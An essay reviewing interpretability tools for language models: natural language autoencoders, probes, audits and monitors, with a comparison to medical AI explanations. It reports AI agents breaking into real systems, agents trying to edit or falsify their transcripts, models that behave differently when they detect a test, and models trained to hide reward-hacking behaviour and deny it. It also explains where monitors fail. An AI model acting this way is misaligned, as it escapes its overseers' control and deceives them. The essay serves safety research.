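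One weakness of this approach is that a proxy may differ from the real problem in the way that matters. A probe that detects harmful requests has learned from examples that people labeled. If a model misled its users in a way nobody had foreseen, there would be no labeled examples of it. A tool like a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, as the question-mark feature did. Comparisons on tasks with plenty of labeled data barely measure this advantage.

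Results on proxy tasks can also be hard to interpret. After their experiments, Smith and colleagues were less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. They found it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that further work could fix, so a team that judges a method by its current scores might abandon it too early.

These are good reasons to test tools on several tasks, including some that require finding an unknown fault, but weaker reasons to go back to judging tools by how sensible their output looks. A method that repeatedly loses to simpler ones may still improve, but its supporters need a measurable result to show that it has.

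### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed a tool that describes internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two further copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbaliser receives the model's activity h at one point in a text and writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
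2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activity and the reconstruction.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average reconstruction error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activity)

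A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The scores started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "harbour" whenever the activity came from a question about insulin, and the reconstructor learned to turn "harbour" back into the right numbers. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description would mislead readers. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose.

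To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on readable summaries. They made these by giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They say this prompt "leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thinking before it was trained in reconstruction, so the plausibility of its accounts is not evidence that they are faithful.

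There is better evidence that the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions rather than on a private code. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because the verbaliser is a full language model and may add its own guesses to what the activity contains. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The verbaliser made false claims of this kind at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were right more often than those that appeared once.

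A researcher can check a claim about the text by reading the text. Most users of the tool want to know about the model's internal processing, which they cannot check this way. The error rate for claims about internal processing is unknown.

### How Anthropic corroborated the descriptions

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers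 much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to its activity.

This is evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to developers. In a similar experiment, editing the description to change the rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

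The most important use so far is detecting evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will overstate how safely it behaves in use. Developers can search its written reasoning for such signs, but they may not appear there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions of 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test.

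By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on ten of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those ten, the written reasoning never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations with users.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers made changes that should make this more or less likely. They rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the model's measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. They also used steering to push the model's activity towards or away from the pattern it showed when told it was being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell as expected.

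These checks support using the tool to compare one test with another, but not reading 26% as the true rate. On a scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than a search of the written reasoning did. The tool sampled fifty points from a response of several thousand tokens (word fragments), and a sample that small can easily miss a short passage. Sampling does not fully explain the gap, though, because even descriptions of the model's internal activity right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

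Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also work, as might asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They prefer their tool partly because a deceptive model could answer falsely. That is reasonable, but only a direct comparison could show how much the tool adds.

### The auditing benchmark

The researchers did compare the tool with alternatives on a second task, finding out why a model misbehaves. Anthropic had trained their target, a version of the older model Claude Haiku 3.5, to misbehave. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the invented study said reward models prefer this.

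An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the target and inspected its internals. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target's odd habits all came from its knowledge of reward-model biases. According to Anthropic, agents with natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without natural language autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

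This is a real advantage on a difficult task, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Three details of the set-up also make the result look better than it would in an ordinary audit.

The researchers read the model's activity just before its middle layer because earlier work on the same target had found a relevant feature there. When they trained the tool two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used for their other tests, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

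The researchers also added a clause to the marking scheme to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought an earlier version gave too little credit to reports that relied on it. The change is defensible, since an auditor who finds the cause inside the model has still found it, but it favours tools that read internals. The researchers settled the scheme by marking 22 reports by hand and did not change it afterwards.

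Finally, the benefit depended on what else the agent could use. When agents could search only the early training documents, which included the invented study, they did well by searching for "reward model", and the new tool added nothing. A developer usually has its own training data, but a harmful habit may not come from any one document, and then searching the data would not help.

The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, much as heatmaps helped researchers investigate the COVID-19 models after accuracy had dropped.

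### Monitors that read text

Audits take place before release or after something has gone wrong. A monitor continuously checks what a model does and can alert a person or stop the action. Most monitors read text, including the model's actions, output and written reasoning, while others read its internal activity.

Text alone has been enough to find some serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, and the fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had left out.

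Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of how many unknown ones the search would catch. The first scan also shows that a monitor can fail because nobody has run it on the right records.

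A monitor may also not be running. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI states that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is OpenAI's estimate after the event, not a measured result.

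Text monitors are also weak because a model can leave things out of the text or change it. The investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. According to Henry, METR judged that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed.

Henry points out that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's contains the word "interpretability", and concludes that nobody read the model's internals. METR could not query the model. The incident therefore shows a need for evidence other than text, but it does not show that existing tools could have supplied it. Henry also quotes DeepMind's view that most current techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length, a description that fits these agents well.

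### Monitors that read internal activity

Linear probes use little enough compute to run all the time, because they only multiply and add numbers the model has already computed. Natural language autoencoders use far too much. They generate about 500 tokens for each point they describe, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard that as roughly the practical limit for a single transcript.

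Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring after seeing how well they detected harmful requests. But even a probe with an AUC of 0.999 on stored prompts may not make a usable monitor, because harmful requests can be so rare that false alarms outnumber them, as in screening for a rare disease. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one in 100 of its alarms will be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half will be. Developers therefore need to measure the detection rate on real traffic at a very low false-alarm rate.

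Monitoring a model's internals also has to be compared with reading the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports such a comparison, made in the laboratory with openly available models. It used individual neurons, the network's basic units, to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples, so they may be most useful where nobody has collected examples yet.

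The field still has little evidence of this kind. The *Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It adds that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team described a change similar to DeepMind's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

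The change is partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors that read the text will miss more of it.

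Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, including attacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. A transcript shows what a model did, but investigators often want to know which part of the situation led to it.

Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production are based on tools that read a model's internal activity, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They therefore supplement text monitors and limits on what a model can access. An internal monitor can be valuable in this role even if it misses many failures, as long as it catches some that the other safeguards miss. To check this, a developer has to count the failures that only the internal monitor detected.

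### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also use evidence about a model's internals and behaviour to argue that it is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less general misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

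Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found alignment training and safeguards less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

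Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their verdict covers the whole safety argument, so it does not show how much interpretability contributed. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, as they say, it could rise with the next model even if the monitoring stays the same.

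### From finding a fault to fewer failures

Researchers have published several cases in which internal tools helped find a fault. In the most practical one, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. These references began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

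The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, so the cause could be confirmed without the tool.

A developer could repair such a fault by removing or correcting the examples, but the case study ends with the discovery of the data and gives no rate of wrong-language answers before and after a repair. DeepMind's team removed the question-mark cue and similar differences from its prompts, which improved a laboratory dataset rather than a model in use.

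Internal tools can also show that an apparent repair has not worked. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it answers fewer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the model's neurons helped them see how. Testing only the model's answers could have made these repairs look successful.

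The studies by Smith and colleagues, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap measure detection, diagnosis or control of a model's behaviour. None measures the failure rate among real users, which is needed to show that a tool reduces failures in use. A developer could measure this by running an internal monitor on a randomly chosen half of its traffic and a text monitor on all of it. People who don't know which half a conversation came from would then count the harmful actions that got through. Serious failures are rare, so the comparison would need a great many conversations, which large developers have.

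## Which medical lessons carry over to general-purpose models

Until someone measures whether interpretability tools reduce failures among users of general-purpose models, medicine's experience is a reason for doubt. The argument runs as follows:

1. In medicine, explanations seldom made AI more reliable in use.
2. They failed for general reasons that have little to do with medicine.
3. The same reasons apply to general-purpose models and the tools for studying them.
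4. Without specific evidence to the contrary, people should therefore expect mechanistic interpretability to do little for the reliability of those models.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists saliency maps and sparse autoencoders among methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". Lack and colleagues argue that the fluency of language models' explanations has worsened a problem that medicine never solved.

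Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how an AI system works as a whole. In their view, earlier methods cannot provide this understanding because they explain the system piece by piece, and mechanistic interpretability should aim to provide it. If they are right, the failure of heatmaps is little evidence that mechanistic interpretability will fail too. But the teams at Anthropic and DeepMind have since turned away from explaining whole networks. The tools they now favour, such as linear probes and natural language autoencoders, give partial explanations, as heatmaps do.

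### How far medicine's experience supports the argument

The evidence against explanations is strongest when clinicians used them to make decisions about individual patients. Even there, few studies measured reliability in live use, so explanations may still help, though this is mostly unproven.

Explanations were more useful to people investigating a model than to doctors using one. Saliency maps and generated images helped researchers narrow down what the COVID-19 classifiers relied on, and a readable curve exposed the asthma error. Afroogh and colleagues similarly criticize explanations meant to win users' trust but support technical analysis of models by specialists. Mechanistic tools are mostly for developers and auditors, so the closest medical precedent is the use of explanations to investigate a suspected fault, which is more encouraging than doctors' experience with heatmaps.

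Some of the reasons explanations failed in medicine were specific to the method or the setting. Grad-CAM can mislead because it averages gradients, and a doctor on a busy ward may have no time to look at an overlay. A more general reason is that an explanation is far shorter than the model. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph. A summary that short leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and safety failures often occur in those cases.

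This is a good argument against trying to summarise a whole model, but a weaker one against asking narrow questions about it. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a chest drain changed one of the model's diagnoses needs only a yes or no.

### Similar failures in tools for language models

Language-model tools also have problems with faithfulness. A sparse autoencoder stands in for part of the model, and its features can change when the meaning of the text does not. Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this in the laboratory on five families of small open models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They listed the 20 most active features for a sentence and for a reworded version of it, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33.

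Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average score between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. Rephrasing the full text gave between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen switched to the workplace sense of "culture", so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Some of these changes may faithfully reflect changes in the underlying model, because its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings.

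An explanation can also leave out the fault. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly from real users' prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers, so the names had caused it.

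The researchers then gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use a tool that reads internal activity: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the wording and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similarly, a heatmap marks a region without showing how it affected the diagnosis.

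This comparison puts the tools at a disadvantage because editing the prompt can only reveal causes that were already in the conversation, which the predictor had access to. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may matter more when the cause is hidden, but they consider the result a bad sign for those cases too.

### Automated readers

A program can check the internal activity behind every word of a conversation, but no clinician could check every heatmap without getting tired. If explanations failed in hospitals mainly because staff were too busy to study them, automation should help.

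In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated readers in the laboratory. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an old open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best addition was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that use the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for targets that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training to deny it. They made almost no difference for targets trained on examples of the behaviour.

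Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. The investigator sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes failed to separate the evidence from noise or draw the right conclusion from it. Clinicians failed in similar ways, so automation solves the problem of time but may not prevent misinterpretation. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

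### Causal tests

Researchers studying a network can also change a component and observe the effect. A doctor cannot do this with a heatmap, and it is probably the largest advantage of mechanistic tools over most medical explanations. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow such changes in their comparison, because changing the model would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to guess.

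Anyone with access to a model can test what causes its behaviour by editing the prompt, without changing the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues' agent ran five to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, at a total cost of about one to two dollars. Changing internals is worth the extra effort when no prompt edit can isolate the suspected cause, such as a model's belief that it is being tested.

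Being able to change a component also doesn't guarantee that the change will fix the model's errors, as the triage study *Interpretability without actionability* found. The gap it reports between what the model represented and what it answered is probably too large, because the program that scored the answers searched for set phrases and missed some urgent advice. With a refined version of the program, the share of emergencies counted as caught rose from 45% to 73%. The study suggests using a probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which doesn't require steering the model.

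### When internal activity is the only evidence

A radiologist who distrusts a heatmap can read the X-ray, but there may be no similar check when a language model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. The model's internal activity may then be the only evidence left.

DeepMind's Neel Nanda makes a modest version of this case in the 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Nanda used to think interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards and now doubts that any current method offers one. Interpretability can still contribute a "de-correlated signal", meaning that it may fail on different cases than tests of a model's output do. The essay also suggests that a model probably has to write down some of its steps on the hardest tasks. Reading those steps is a weaker safeguard now that newer models can solve more problems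 without writing them out.

If a model's internal activity is the only evidence, nobody can confirm that an interpretability tool's output is correct. Developers can measure the tool's error rate on cases with known answers and hope that the same rate holds for cases without them.

Another option is to use a tool only to suggest causes, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues question how much this adds. They examined four published investigations that used natural language autoencoders, including the one that traced Russian replies to faulty training data. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. This is a useful baseline, but the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contained hints. Evidence that shows which of several plausible explanations is right can also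 save an investigator a lot of work.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to check

A pneumonia detector has one task, and later tests usually show whether it was right. *Beyond Explainability*, an article on radiology, notes that researchers who find a feature for a collapsed lung can compare it with radiologists' labels. Nobody has comparable labels for "deception" that cover forms people have not yet recognised.

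Users of general-purpose models also get less feedback on whether the output is right. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. If the prediction is often wrong, the owner soon stops believing it. But someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a legal dispute may never find out that the summary left something out. Lack and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

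Thorough testing, medicine's main alternative to explanation, is harder to apply to general-purpose models too. The comparison with drugs, which the Future of Life Institute also uses to argue for rigorous testing of AI, is weaker for these models. A drug trial covers a stated use in a defined group of patients, but no trial can cover everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, which may range from writing software to advising on a divorce.

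A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas an X-ray classifier applies the same computation to the same film whether or not the film is part of a trial. Anthropic has detected this kind of test awareness in Claude. It makes the benefit of any safeguard harder to measure, but it also weakens the case for relying on output tests alone. This gives developers a reason, which hospitals never had, to study a model's internals.

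Replacing the black box with a readable model, as Rudin recommends, is not yet practical for general-purpose models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their computation much easier to trace. These models perform worse than ordinary models of the same size, cost more to train, and are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

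On balance, the medical argument justifies low initial expectations of mechanistic interpretability, especially for reassuring users about single outputs. The argument is weaker for finding and tracing faults, because medical explanations had some success there and tools that examine a model's internals allow better experiments.

### Proposed standards

Several groups have proposed rules for judging interpretability research. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines, and they cite as a precedent GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Their example guidelines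 include reporting failures as well as successes, testing a method on a random network, and confirming any claimed cause by intervening on it. They also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes three criteria for an explanation: a test could prove it wrong, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts what the model will do. The paper concludes that none of four common families of methods meets all three. Attention maps meet none, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

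These standards concern the quality of an explanation, and a tool could meet them without preventing any failures. The highest standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is closer to reliability because it requires a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks.

### A test that could show a gain in reliability

A convincing test would combine these standards with what medical researchers learned from their own trials:

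1. Collect models with planted faults, models with faults that arose in ordinary training, and models with no known fault.
2. Don't tell the investigators which is which, and fix the scoring rules before they begin.
3. Give some investigators the internal tools, and give others the same time and money to spend on the best methods that need no internal access.
4. Report the results separately for outputs the model got right and outputs it got wrong.
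5. Put the resulting repair or monitor into use and count the failures that reach users.

In the laboratory study *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, with access only to its predictions and without being told which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of altered copies.

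A program written to look for the same three kinds of flaw found all 24. Letting GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two clean networks barely improved its descriptions of what they computed. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and the study could measure this false alarm rate only because it included such models. The instructions named the three kinds of problem, so the study does not show whether an auditor would find a kind that nobody had thought of.

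Planted faults have a further weakness, because how easily tools find them depends on how researchers planted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have the same harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven different ways. They matched how often the models showed the quirk, but tools that read internal activity still found it much more easily in some models than in others. Blending the quirk into the model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Karvonen and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that a planted quirk is often represented inside the model as an idea that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas ordinary faults usually come from something in the prompt. A test therefore needs ordinary faults too, and editing prompts is one way to establish their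 causes.

Separate results for wrong outputs matter because people's average performance can improve even when they do worse on those cases, as happened when explanations helped laypeople judge moles. If 95% of an AI agent's actions are harmless, a tool that makes reviewers more willing to approve any action can raise their overall score while letting more harmful actions through.

### What a second monitor adds

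A monitor's detection rate does not show how much it adds to the safeguards already in place. If a text monitor catches 80 of 100 known faults and an internal monitor catches 60, including 50 that the text monitor also caught, adding the internal monitor catches 10 more faults.

| | Internal monitor catches it | Internal monitor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor catches it | 50 | 30 |
| Text monitor misses it | 10 | 10 |

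Together the two monitors catch 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 faults, so the internal monitor adds 10. With the same detection rates, it would have added none if the text monitor had already caught all 60 of its faults, and 20 if it had caught everything the text monitor missed. A weak monitor that fails on different cases can therefore be more useful than a strong one that duplicates existing checks. The developer should compare the internal monitor with a second text monitor of similar cost, and choose the second text monitor if it would catch 12 more faults without raising more false alarms than the internal one.

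False alarms about faulty outputs can far outnumber true ones, as they can with harmful requests. Suppose one output in 10,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 95% of faults but also flags 1% of sound outputs. In a million outputs, the monitor would raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts would be correct. At five minutes per alert, staff would need about 840 hours to check them all and find the 95 faults.

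The triage study shows how much performance can drop between prepared test cases and real ones. On cases written by a physician, two thirds of which were dangerous, 62 of the language model's 84 alarms were right (74%). On real patient messages, 6% of which were dangerous, three of its 21 alarms were right (14%).

A second check on the flagged outputs can help. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are true. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the same harmless phrase triggers both, many more false alerts will get through.

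A trial of the internal monitor in live use would also have to be large. Assume that one output in 10,000 has a fault, that the text monitor catches 80% of faults, and that the two monitors together catch 90%. In a million outputs, the text monitor would miss about 20 faults when used alone, and the two together would miss about 10. In a trial with a million outputs in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15, so the trial should be at least twice that size. Reviewing random outputs would find missed faults slowly, so the developer would also need user complaints and reports of damage, collected in the same way for both groups.
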